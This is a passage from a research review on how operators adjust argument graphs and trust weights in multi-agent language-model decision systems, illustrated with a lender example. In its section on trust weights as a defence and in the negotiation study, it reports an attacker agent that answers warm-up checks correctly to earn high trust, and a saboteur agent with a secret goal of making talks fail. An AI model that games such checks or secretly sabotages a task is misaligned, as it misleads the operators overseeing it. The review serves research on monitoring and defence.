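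Yin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated graphs. Some had 10 to 100 statements and about as many edges, like the graphs used in film recommendation or fraud detection. Others were structured like small neural networks, with up to 904 edges. The algorithm reached the target every time, although a few graphs needed more than one starting point, and the slowest group took 12.5 seconds on average. However, the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution was certain to exist. The statements in these graphs also had no content, so the tests can't show whether the new weights were more sensible than the old ones.

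That matters because many sets of weights usually reach the same target. In the first example, the claim has a strength of 0.4 whether the weights on the supporter's and attacker's edges are 0.5 and 1 or 0 and 1/3. But if the next application has a supporter of strength 0.9 and an attacker of strength 0.3, the first setting approves it and the second refuses it. The operator therefore can't choose between the settings by checking only that they reach the target in one case.

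### Graphs written by language models

In recent systems, a language model usually supplies the statements and the numbers. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic design in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those arguments. In either version, it then rates its confidence in every argument, and DF-QuAD uses these ratings as base scores to calculate whether the claim is true.

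A person can contest the result by changing a base score or adding an argument. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the base score of an argument for the claim never weakens the claim, and that raising the base score of an argument against it never strengthens it. The same holds for adding arguments. In one of their examples, the system wrongly classified a claim as false because it had given a fallacious argument against the claim a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the answer.

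The paper also describes such changes as having a measurable effect, which this theorem does not guarantee. Under DF-QuAD, if one attacker has a strength of 1, then A is 1 regardless of the other attackers, so an operator can raise or lower their scores with no effect. Freedman and colleagues report that another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

Accuracy was about the same as when the model reasoned step by step in ordinary text. With GPT-4o mini, the best version got 81% of claims about common misconceptions right, compared with 79% for step-by-step reasoning, and 71% of medical claims, compared with 72%. But the best versions let the model rate the claim as well as the arguments. When the claim started from a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, the larger GPT-4o's accuracy on medical claims fell from 83% to 74%. Much of the accuracy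 therefore came from the model's rating of the claim, which no edge weight can change.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to several agents. Three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim and label each one as for or against it. The system joins the arguments into one tree, and GPT-4o mini scores each argument for relevance, accuracy and ambiguity. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final score from the argument scores and the structure of the tree.

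| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, far more than any other design choice. The scorer has more influence than any of the three agents that write the arguments, but a table of the agents' weights would not include it. The formula made the system steadier than a free debate. When Llama and Phi debated with GPT-4o mini as judge, accuracy on common misconceptions ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on which model opened and which side each took. MArgE scored about 82% with the same two models.

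MArgE does not give each agent a trust weight, but a designer could easily add one by multiplying all the edges from an agent's arguments by the same number. The guarantee would not cover this weight, because it applies to one edge at a time and an agent can argue on both sides. Suppose the credit-history agent makes an argument of strength 0.7 for a loan and another of strength 0.5 against it, and the debt agent makes an argument of strength 0.2 against it. With a base score of 0.5, the loan scores 0.55 and the system approves it. An operator who thinks the credit-history agent is too strict then halves its weight. Support falls to 0.35 and attack to 0.40, so the system refuses the loan.

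These experiments used models that are now old. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tried the approach of Freedman and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six sets of real debates and discussions. The approach got about 65% right, compared with 74% when the model simply answered. They used the weaker version, in which the claim starts at 0.5, but the result suggests that an argument graph can make a capable model much less accurate.

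The paper's own method reached 78.4% accuracy. It assigns an agent to each speaker in the debate and takes the claim's starting score from a separate model that specialises in decisions. That model alone reached 77.0%, so the graph added only about 1.4 points. Giving the edges their own weights raised accuracy by 1.7 points over using a single score for each argument and its relevance. When a language model received the same graph with all its numbers and made the decision itself, accuracy was only 75.1%, which favours letting code do the calculation.

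One of the debates also shows that changing the weights of edges not directly connected to a claim can reverse the decision about it. The claim, which proved correct, was that the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport would gain more support from the audience. Two rebuttals helped the claim by attacking arguments against it. With their edges in place, the claim had a strength of 0.526 and the system accepted it. When Han and colleagues set those two edge weights to zero, the strength fell to 0.492 and the system rejected the claim.

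### An override without a person

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains decisions by changing edges in its argument trees. Several copies of a language model act as experts, and each proposes an answer and comments on the others' reasoning. A coordinating model scores the arguments. Each proposed answer has its own tree, and the system chooses the answer with the strongest root. It leaves out arguments whose wording is too close to earlier ones, which reduces double counting.

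To find out which arguments mattered, ARGORA deletes one edge at a time and recalculates. In the example with one supporter and one attacker, deleting the supporter's edge lowers the claim from 0.6 to 0.2, and deleting the attacker's edge raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. The supporter therefore contributed +0.4 and the attacker −0.3. This doesn't require rerunning the conversation, as removing an agent would, but it measures only an argument's effect on the formula's result, not its effect on what the other experts wrote.

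ARGORA also has an override, but no person triggers it. The coordinating model reads a summary of the discussion without seeing the scores, then rates its confidence in each answer. If the answer it rates highest differs from the formula's winner and its confidence is high enough, the system looks for a single edge whose deletion would make that answer win. If several edges would work, it favours one whose deletion changes the graph little and brings the scores close to the model's confidence ratings. The final graph then supports the model's answer, but only because the system chose an edge to fit an answer the model had already chosen.

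With DF-QuAD, this feature hardly affected accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, three scores rose or fell by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and four stayed the same. The word "override" in ARGORA's log does not mean that a human reviewed the decision.

Other designs give a person final control. In *GroundWork* (2026), a language model can suggest changes to the graph, but they take effect only when a human accepts them. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) gives users a slider to adjust the confidence in each argument and buttons to add new arguments.

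Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, combine such sliders with a chat system, and there the user's change is closer to a request. In their demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another peer review, and the graph gives the idea a strength of 40%. The researcher raises the score of the argument about spare capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, and the formula immediately updates the result to 52%. The researcher then submits the change with a note. The model accepts it, removes an objection that the note has answered, and draws a new graph with a strength of 63%. The instructions also allowed the model to keep its original graph, provided it gave a reason. The formula's response to the slider was exact, but the researcher could not have predicted the model's response from it. (How well models follow weights in their instructions is a separate question.)

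### Correcting one case or all of them

Most of these systems write a new graph for every question, so a correction to one graph doesn't carry over to the next question. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that builds graphs many cases share. ArgEval uses clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to write one general graph for each of nine treatments. Each argument has a condition, such as the patient's age, and the system drops the arguments whose conditions a patient doesn't meet.

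For one patient, the system ranked surgery and an intensive course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the arguments against radiotherapy and lowered those in favour, enough to bring its score below 0.5. The graph already contained the right objections to surgery, but the model had not linked them to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two patient details. Across all 360 test patients, the share of recommendations that matched the expected labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as the underlying model achieved without any graph.

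This is the best evidence here that correcting one case can improve others, but it is a single demonstration. The researchers deliberately started from a mediocre version of the system, and they didn't measure the effects of the new scores and the new descriptions separately, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed. Shared graphs also spread mistakes. The match rate varied from 44% to 88% depending on the settings used to build the graphs, which Dejl and colleagues attribute to flaws in the general graphs that affect every later case.

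### Good reasons and convenient ones

An operator who can reach any attainable answer by changing weights can also make that answer look justified. A loan officer who wants to approve a friend's application could give the algorithm of Yin and colleagues a target of 0.51 and get weights that produce it. The resulting graph would have the same arguments as before and correct arithmetic, and a reader would see nothing odd in it.

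This is a serious objection to starting from the desired answer, but not to changing weights in general. In the example from Freedman and colleagues, the person found a fallacy in an argument and then lowered its score, so a reviewer can check whether the argument is fallacious. If operators have to name the faulty argument before seeing the new result, it is harder, though still possible, for them to work backwards from the answer they want.

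Weights that apply to every applicant are easier to test. If the officer changes them, the lender can run the new weights on past loans whose outcomes it knows, and weights chosen to suit one friend will probably do worse on those loans. A graph written for a single application has no other cases to test it on. Convenient weights are therefore hardest to detect in systems that write a graph for each application, which are also the systems where such weights are easiest to set.

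The other problem is the formula's inputs. A language model usually supplies the numbers, and the graph can't show why the model produced them. Supporters of these systems call the graph a faithful explanation, which is true in the sense that the decision follows from the numbers shown. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. People don't necessarily choose better numbers. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives every edge a weight of 0.3 only for illustration, and warns that a stable calculation doesn't make the decision valid.

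In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) measured how much the inputs matter by keeping DF-QuAD and changing only the method for estimating the model's confidence in each argument. On claims about common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini was right 75% of the time when it stated its confidence directly. When the researchers inferred its confidence from how much its repeated answers varied, accuracy was 61% with one method and 51% with another, which is no better than guessing.

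An operator who spots a bad input still has to correct the right number. Suppose the supporter of strength 0.8 in the first example is the statement that the applicant has a secure job, and the operator learns that the job ends in March. Halving the edge weight gives the right decision, a refusal. But the edge weight stands for how much job security matters to repayment, and that hasn't changed. If the lender uses the same edge for every applicant, a secure job will now count for less in every application. The operator should instead correct the base score, which was the mistaken number, for this applicant only.

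## If the agents converse, do they follow the weights they are given?

When agents talk to each other before deciding, the operator may be able to adjust only the trust weights written into their prompts, rather than a formula. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a label such as "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650" precedes each peer's message, and the receiving agent is instructed to add up the trust behind each answer.

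The obvious test is to change only the weight and see whether the agents behave differently. Several studies come close to this. They find that models respond to stated weights, sometimes far too strongly, but that the response also depends on the model and the wording.

### How opinions move in a conversation

To say what following a weight would look like, one needs a model of the conversation. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the standard one in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence each other. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's next belief mixes its initial belief, its current belief and a weighted average of its peers' beliefs:

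next = γ × initial + (1 − γ)α × current + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × peers' average

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness (its attachment to its initial belief) and α is its inertia. The trust weights are inside the peers' average, where they add up to 1.

Suppose the lender's income agent starts out 90% confident that a loan is sound. It hears only from the credit-history agent, which puts the figure at 10% and never moves. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the three terms count for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. After one round the income agent is at

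0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

After two rounds the income agent's belief is at 0.45, so it now favours refusal, and it eventually settles at 0.37. The middle term does not affect this final value, which depends only on the ratio of the other two weights, 0.4 for the peer and 0.2 for the initial belief. The agent therefore ends up two-thirds of the way from its initial belief to its peer's view, and this fraction is its susceptibility.

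In a larger group, every agent has an equation like this one, and solving them together gives the final beliefs. If some agents are stubborn, the group usually doesn't reach full agreement, but its average belief is always a weighted average of the initial beliefs. The weight on an agent's initial belief is its total influence, because it measures how far the group's average would move if that agent had started with a different belief. Stubborn agents gain influence whether or not they are competent. In the extreme case, where one agent never changes its belief and all the others have γ = 0, everyone connected to that agent ends up with its belief.

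### The agent in the middle

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* uses this model to work out how much influence a completely stubborn attacker has in three positions. In a star network, one hub exchanges messages with every other agent, and those others, the leaves, hear only from the hub. In a fully connected network, everyone hears from everyone. With six agents and a susceptibility of 2/3, the paper's formulas give the attacker the following shares of the final average:

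| Attacker's position | Others give it a weight of 0.2 | Others give it a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fully connected | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An equal share would be 0.17. Cutting the weight works in the fully connected network and on a leaf, but has no effect at the hub. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, and the weights on an agent's neighbours must add up to 1, so the hub's weight is 1 whatever trust score the operator assigns.

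The hub attacker has more than half of the total influence whenever the leaves' susceptibility is above 0.4. Adding honest leaves doesn't solve the problem, since the attacker's share only falls towards the susceptibility itself, here 0.67. The operator would have to let the leaves talk to one another or make them more stubborn, which also makes them worse at learning from each other. Many systems are laid out as stars, with an orchestrator agent at the hub that hands out the work and collects the results. In those systems, who talks to whom may well matter more than any trust weight.

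Real language models don't compute these equations, so the researchers tested how well the equations describe the models' behavior. They ran six models on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. The agents talked for ten rounds and reported after each one how likely they thought each option was. The fitted equations had an R² between 0.851 and 0.982, depending on the model and task, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers fitted the equations to the earlier rounds and used them to predict the last three, R² was between 0.766 and 0.968.

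This is an impressive fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that agents follow the weights in their prompts. The researchers estimated the equation's weights from the agents' behaviour, so the fit shows only that some set of weights describes the conversations well, and that set may not be the one the operator wrote.

One agent in six had instructions to defend a wrong answer. On questions the team got right without an attacker, the researchers counted how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. As predicted, the attack succeeded most often when the attacker was at the hub (65% on average), less often in a fully connected network (33%), and least often when the attacker was at a leaf (24%).

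### Trust weights as a defence

The researchers then added the trust labels. In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten questions with known answers, and each agent's trust weight is fixed at its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. In the spot-check version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the system updates the weights on a random 20% of the real questions, which therefore also need known answers. The last two columns show an attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly to earn a high weight.

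| Attack success | No weights | Warm-up | Spot checks | Gamed warm-up | Gamed warm-up, then spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The gamed warm-up is the best evidence in this literature that agents act on a stated weight. On the real questions, both kinds of attacker defend wrong answers under the same instructions, and they differ mainly in the weight shown before their messages. With GPT-OSS-120B, that difference raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 95%, which would not have happened if the model had ignored the weights.

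Without any weights, the attack succeeded against the same model only 9% of the time, so an operator who states a wrong weight can do far more damage than one who states none. Spot checks undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no weights. MiniMax-M2.5 also did worse with spot checks against an ordinary attacker, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across models.

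These figures also cast some doubt on the theorem about hubs. Because they are averages over the three positions, GPT-5 mini's average of 0.02 with warm-up weights means its figure for hub attacks can't have been above about 0.07. Without weights, that figure must have been at least 0.19 if the hub was the most dangerous position, as it was in the other tests. So the labels apparently did protect leaves from a bad hub, probably because a leaf keeps its own answer when it sees a very low score next to the only message it receives. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, that is a rise in the leaf's stubbornness or inertia, not a change in its peer weights. The theorem is correct for weights that must add up to 1, but agents don't necessarily treat numbers in a prompt as weights of that kind.

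All of this depends on having questions with known answers. A lender could mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows, as long as the agents can't tell them from new ones. That would catch an agent that is wrong about everything, but would probably miss one that is wrong only about, say, self-employed applicants, unless the old applications included enough of them. The researchers acknowledge that stopping an attacker who targets only specific decisions would require a subtler defence.

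### A number without instructions

The prompts in those experiments contained forceful instructions as well as numbers, so it is hard to tell which caused the results. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Five agents negotiate over a project, a deal needs four votes, and one agent has a secret goal of making the talks fail. The same five agents play 20 games. After each game, they score how much they trust each other, and they carry only these scores into the next game.

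By the fifth game, 82.5% to 100% of the honest agents' assessments ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy agent, depending on the model and which of three scoring methods was used. But showing the agents accurate scores did not significantly raise the number of deals in any condition. The results were clearest for Grok 4.1 Fast in games where one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer.

| What the honest agents received | Games ending in a deal |
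|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5–45.0% |
| The same scores, with advice on using them | 61.5–66.0% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with the advice | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with the advice | 55.5% |

The second and third rows have identical numbers, so the advice accounts for the whole gain of 16.5 to 30.5 points. The last two rows suggest the numbers matter too, because the advice helped less when the scores carried no information. With two hard bargainers, the gain from the advice shrank to between 3.5 and 8 points, which could be due to chance.

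The same advice changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of deals by at most four points with two hard bargainers, even though Gemini's own scores were the most accurate in the study. Around 90% of its failed games with trust scores included a near miss, in which a single hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting down a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. In 74–94% of these cases the hard bargainer ignored its trust scores or set them aside, compared with 10–16% for Grok. One Gemini agent reasoned that its high trust in another party didn't oblige it to accept that party's proposal.

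That agent had a point. Trustworthy parties can make poor offers, and the agents had their own interests to defend, unlike the lender's agents. The hard bargainers usually knew who the saboteur was, but they noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its certain "no" made their own vote decisive. An operator can't fix that failure of inference by correcting a trust score. And since two models given the same advice behaved so differently, an operator who switches models has to test a stated weight again.

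### Agreement on what?

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues gave agents their weights as percentages. They linked 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in mostly random networks, and gave each a position for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism. The agents then exchanged statements for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to put 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours.

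The percentages made a difference. When the researchers removed the self-weights but kept the two characters, the spread of opinions at the end doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time it took for disagreement to halve was also close to what the mathematics predicts from the table of weights. (That match is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because the prediction also depends on how many neighbours each agent has, and well-connected groups would agree sooner in any case.)

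The weights did not, however, predict which opinion the agents would agree on. With γ = 0, the Friedkin–Johnsen model becomes the older DeGroot model, in which the group settles on an average of the initial opinions, weighted by how central each agent is in the network. Yazici and colleagues used the DeGroot model to forecast whether each group would end up for, against or neutral. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The topic mattered much more. Groups discussing Bitcoin tended to turn against it even when most of their agents had started in favour, while groups discussing veganism tended to favour it.

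The Friedkin–Johnsen model may fit better because, unlike the DeGroot model, it has a term for an opinion that an agent never fully gives up. Here that opinion seems to have been the underlying language model's default view of Bitcoin, not the position assigned in the prompt. Every agent ran on the same language model and so had the same bias, which moving weight between agents could not remove. If all of a lender's agents run on a language model that is biased against applicants with short credit histories, long discussions will probably drift towards refusal under any weights.

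### Plus and minus signs in words

Operators can also describe the relations between agents in words. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to every agent's prompt about how each pair regarded each other, how much they trusted each other or how they responded to each other's proposals. Each relation was fully positive or fully negative. The researchers did not change who could speak, who could read what or how votes were counted, so any change in behaviour had to come from the added text.

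In one test, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) debated 1,000 exam questions. When the text about responding to proposals changed from all negative to all positive, the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimity rose from 33.8% to 76.9%. But fewer of those unanimous answers were right, 58.4% compared with 66.9%. As a result, the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimous error rose from 11.2% to 32.0%.

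Agents can agree more often while their final vote becomes less accurate, so an operator could be wrong to take more agreement as a success. Fully positive relations lowered the accuracy of the final vote in 10 of 12 comparisons with a baseline that had no text about relations. Shen and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving such text out when accuracy is the goal, unless a test shows that it helps.

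A sign in a prompt also works differently from a sign in a formula. A link with a weight of zero in a formula is the same as no link, but telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered both agreement and accuracy in all 12 comparisons on exam questions, relative to saying nothing about their relations. The wording and order of the prompt also changed the size of a sign's effect. On the first 100 questions, switching from negative to positive relations raised agreement by 31.9 points with the original text, 39.6 points with a paraphrase and 43.3 points with the same statements in a different order.

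The direction of the effect also varied. On exam questions, positive relations produced more agreement than negative ones in all six comparisons for the open-weight team, but in only one of six for a team of GPT models. In a separate simulation of fishermen sharing a fish stock, positive relations usually helped the group avoid overfishing. The benefit depended on which pairs the text mentioned, even though the text didn't change who could talk to whom. For groups of five Llama 3.3 agents, describing a chain of positive relations raised the overall score by 41 points over no relational text, while describing a tree raised it by 0.3.

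### Weights in code

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* uses an equation to apply the weights instead of leaving this to the agents. Seven agents judge whether a claim is true, read their neighbours' judgments, then judge the claim again. Code then combines each agent's answer with its neighbours' answers, and the agents' prompt includes the words "the final state is computed by the system". The operator sets a self-weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much an agent's own answer counts.

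Agents can't ignore a weight like this, but it controls less than it seems to. At a self-weight of 1, the equation gives an agent's neighbours no weight. Groups of GPT-4o agents that could all read each other's reports still became unanimous at this setting, in 2.9 rounds on average. They took 5.8 rounds at a self-weight of 0, where the equation counts only the neighbours. The agents were presumably persuading each other through the reports, which the equation doesn't control.

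The study also tested a version without the equation, in which agents relied on the text alone. This version was right 76% of the time in the same GPT-4o groups, compared with 85% for the equation at the best self-weight, 0.75. That doesn't prove that enforced weights beat stated ones, because the agents in the text-only version received no weights at all. With the self-weight at 0, the equation did slightly worse than the text alone, at 74%, so guaranteeing in code that a weight applies can reduce accuracy if the weight is bad.

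In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), code decides which messages an agent sees. Each of an agent's peers gets a score based on how much the agent has heard from them and how prominent they are in the network. The program raises every score to the power 1/β, scales the results to add up to 1, and shows the agent messages from the smallest set of peers whose shares total at least 0.9. If three peers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent sees all three at β = 1. At β = 0.3 their shares become 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, so it sees the first two, and at β = 0.1 it sees only the first.

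In one test of this control, 24 agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B each held a different clue, and a confident agent with the wrong answer had the most prominent position. Going from a narrow setting, where agents saw little besides the confident agent's messages, to a wide one raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to unmask a hidden enemy, the gain was 61 points. Adding agents didn't help at the narrow setting, because the new agents listened to the same wrong source.

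Liu and colleagues also tried limiting each agent's share of the group's attention. The more an agent's messages crowd out the others, the more the program penalizes them. With this rule, accuracy on the clue problems at the narrow setting rose from 10% to 61% during the discussion. The operator didn't have to know which agent was wrong. But the rule would hold back a prominent agent just as much if it were right, so it suits problems where knowledge is spread among the agents better than ones where a single agent is the expert.

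### Which controls bind?

| Control | What the operator can rely on | How the agent's view can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a message | The recipient never reads it | Another agent repeats it |
| Cutting an edge | The recipient gets nothing directly from that agent | Another agent passes it on |
| Weighting the final answers in code | The count uses exactly this weight | Others adopted the view before the count |
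| Stating a weight or sign in a prompt | The text is in the prompt | The model gives the view more or less weight than the text asks for |

The first three controls bind, each at one point in the process. The last is a request.

The gap in the third row is easy to overlook. Suppose the lender decides that the credit-history agent is unreliable and sets its weight in the final count to zero, but leaves it in the discussion. In the earlier example, the income agent had switched to refusal by the second round after hearing the credit-history agent's view. The income agent's refusal now counts for 0.25 and the debt agent's approval for 0.15, so the lender still refuses the loan. The override worked as the code specified, but the excluded agent still decided the case by changing the income agent's vote.

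To keep that agent's view out, the operator also has to block its messages, or collect the other agents' answers before it sends any. If all the agents answer before any discussion, a weight in code controls everything their answers contribute, but the agents miss whatever they would have learned from each other. In a star network, cutting the hub's edges leaves the other agents unable to exchange messages, so the operator has to connect them to each other first.

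An operator who can only write weights into prompts should treat each weight as a guess about how the model will react. The operator can check it by running the same past cases several times with the weight as written, with a very different weight and with no weight text. The runs without weight text matter because a number meant to change nothing can still change the result, as the neutral relations showed. If the two weights lead to the same decisions, the control is a pseudo-option. If the decisions differ, the model reacts to the number, but the operator still has to find out whether it reacts by the right amount.

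## Does an override last while the weights keep learning?

A weight override lasts until a person lifts it, but learning can undo an adjustment very quickly.

Suppose the credit-history agent has a trust score of 0.9, which the lender's system updates as a moving average that keeps 90% of the old score after each case. The operator cuts the score to 0.1, but the agent's marks go on averaging 0.9. The first update brings the score to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Every later update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n updates the score is

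0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

The score is 0.475 after six updates, 0.517 after seven and 0.80 after twenty. A deeper cut hardly helps, since a score cut to zero passes 0.5 after eight updates instead of seven. If the system kept 99% of the old score at each update, the cut would last for 69 updates, but the system would learn more slowly.

Under other rules, the same cut can last much longer or fade for other reasons:

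- If trust is the agent's share of correct answers, the operator has to edit the record itself. An agent whose record now reads 1 right out of 10 passes 0.5 after 11 more cases at 90% accuracy. If the record reads 100 out of 1,000, that takes about 1,000 cases.
- Under multiplicative weights, a cut is a handicap. With the learning rate used earlier for the lender, cutting an agent's share from 0.6 to 0.1 is equivalent to charging it with about 28 extra mistakes. An agent that errs on 10% of applications, while the others err on 20%, needs about 280 applications to make that up. One that is no better than the others has no tendency to recover.
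- In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trust drifts back towards a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. A score of 0.1 would rise to 0.3 in a month without a single new case.

Raising a score is no more durable. Under the rule that Nipu and colleagues analyse, with failures counting triple, an agent that behaves well 30% of the time ends up with a score of about 0.13, even if an operator starts it at 0.9.

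### When should learning win?

Relearning helps when the operator was wrong. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and the operator sets the strong one's weight to zero after a single bad refusal. If the override lasted, accuracy would fall from 95% to 60%. A system that restores the agent's weight after a few dozen cases limits that loss.

If learning undoes an override, that is a fault when the operator knows something that the marks don't reflect. The credit-history agent may be penalizing applicants for their postcode in a way the law forbids. Repayment records would not reveal this, and the agent might even get better marks for it. Or the agency that supplies its data may be about to change format, so the agent's past marks are no guide to how it will perform next week. Delayed marks cause a similar problem, because those that arrive this month may concern loans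 from two years ago, when the agent ran on a different model.

Before changing a weight, the operator should work out whether the marks would confirm the reason for the change if that reason were correct. If they would, an adjustment is usually enough; otherwise, further learning will undo it, even if the operator is right.

### Ways to make a change last

| Remedy | What learning can still change | Cost in accuracy | Upkeep |
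|---|---|---|---|
| One-time reset | Everything | Small if the operator is wrong, but little gain if the operator is right | Repeat after every few updates |
| Cap or floor | The weight, within the limit | None unless the best weight lies outside the limit | Review the limit when the agent changes |
| Fixed value | The other weights | Grows as the agent changes | Decide when to lift it |
| Suspended learning | Nothing | Grows as any agent changes | Retest all the agents regularly |
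| Operator's reason fed back as data | Everything | Depends on whether the operator's labels are right | Keep labelling new cases |

A reset suits a one-off event, such as replacing an agent's underlying model, after which the old score means little. It is impractical as an ongoing control, because an operator with 100 outcomes a day would have to reset the score in the first example about 17 times a day to keep it under 0.5.

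With a cap of 0.4, the same score would climb for five updates and then stop. The updates would overwrite the operator's 0.1, but the score could not exceed 0.4 and could still fall if the agent got worse. *SGTO-MAS* (2026), a security system for teams of language models, already keeps trust scores within bounds, though for numerical stability and readability. It also corrects the scores of agents with few interactions.

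A floor keeps an agent from losing all its weight. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes two ways to impose one on multiplicative weights. "Fixed share" moves a fraction α of every agent's weight to the other agents after each case, while "projection" finds the closest set of weights that respects the floor. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) proves nearly the same guarantee for both. The choice still matters to an operator, because fixed share pulls all the weights towards equality even when none is near the floor. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses a version of fixed share in which each of n agents keeps at least α/n. With α set to 0.03, that version would erase half of an operator's cut to an agent's weight in about 23 cases if the agents were equally good.

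How much a floor reduces accuracy depends on how the system uses the weights. With floors of 0.05 for the two agents that are 60% accurate, the 95% accurate agent still has 0.9 of the weight and decides every majority vote, so accuracy doesn't change. A system that follows one agent, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, would lose 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Fixed weights become outdated when the agents' accuracy changes. If all three agents are right 60% of the time, equal weights are ideal and give 65% accuracy. Suppose the operator fixes the weights there and an engineer later repairs one agent, which reaches 95%. The fixed weights then give 82% accuracy, while following the repaired agent alone would give 95%. The system can reduce this risk by calculating a shadow score, the value the weight would have had without the override, so that the operator can see when it differs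 from the fixed weight.

Suspending learning has the same drawback for every agent at once. A milder option is to freeze the weights between scheduled updates and limit how far each update can move them. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* recommends this for learned weights, partly because anyone who can influence the marks could otherwise steer the weights.

The last remedy is to use the operator's judgment as evidence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' decisions as extra training labels where the true outcome is missing, provided the experts decide such cases consistently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines these labels with real outcomes, in simulations where outcomes existed only for cases a human had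 selected. The method did best in every scenario except the one designed to make it fail. One danger is that if experts consistently make the same mistake, the system will learn it as fact.

A moving average is a poor way to record the operator's reason for an override. If the operator supplied one mark in twenty, all of them zero, the score would still settle at about 0.86. To hold it at 0.5, the operator would have to supply 44% of all marks, again all zero. If the agent is bad only at judging self-employed applicants, a separate score for that group, with correctly labelled cases, would help far more.

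### Evidence that never arrives

A cut to an agent's weight can also last too long. If the system stops consulting the agent, there are no new answers to score, so the weight can't recover even after an engineer fixes the agent. The simplest solution is to keep collecting and scoring the agent's answers without counting them in the decision.

That solves only part of the problem for a lender, because a refused applicant never has the chance to repay. If the silenced agent is good at spotting bad risks that the others miss, the lender makes those loans, some default, and the agent's record improves. But if it is good at spotting applicants who would repay but whom the others reject, the lender refuses them and never gets the evidence that the override was a mistake.

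Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. The bank starts with a minimum credit score, collects repayment data on the applicants it accepts, and learns a new rule from that data. With 10,000 sampled scores, starting at a minimum of 650 or higher led to a practically useless rule, while more lenient starts could come close to the best possible rule. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that if a fixed cutoff starts too strict and the algorithm never accepts anyone the previous rule would have refused, the algorithm can't reach the best rule however long it learns.

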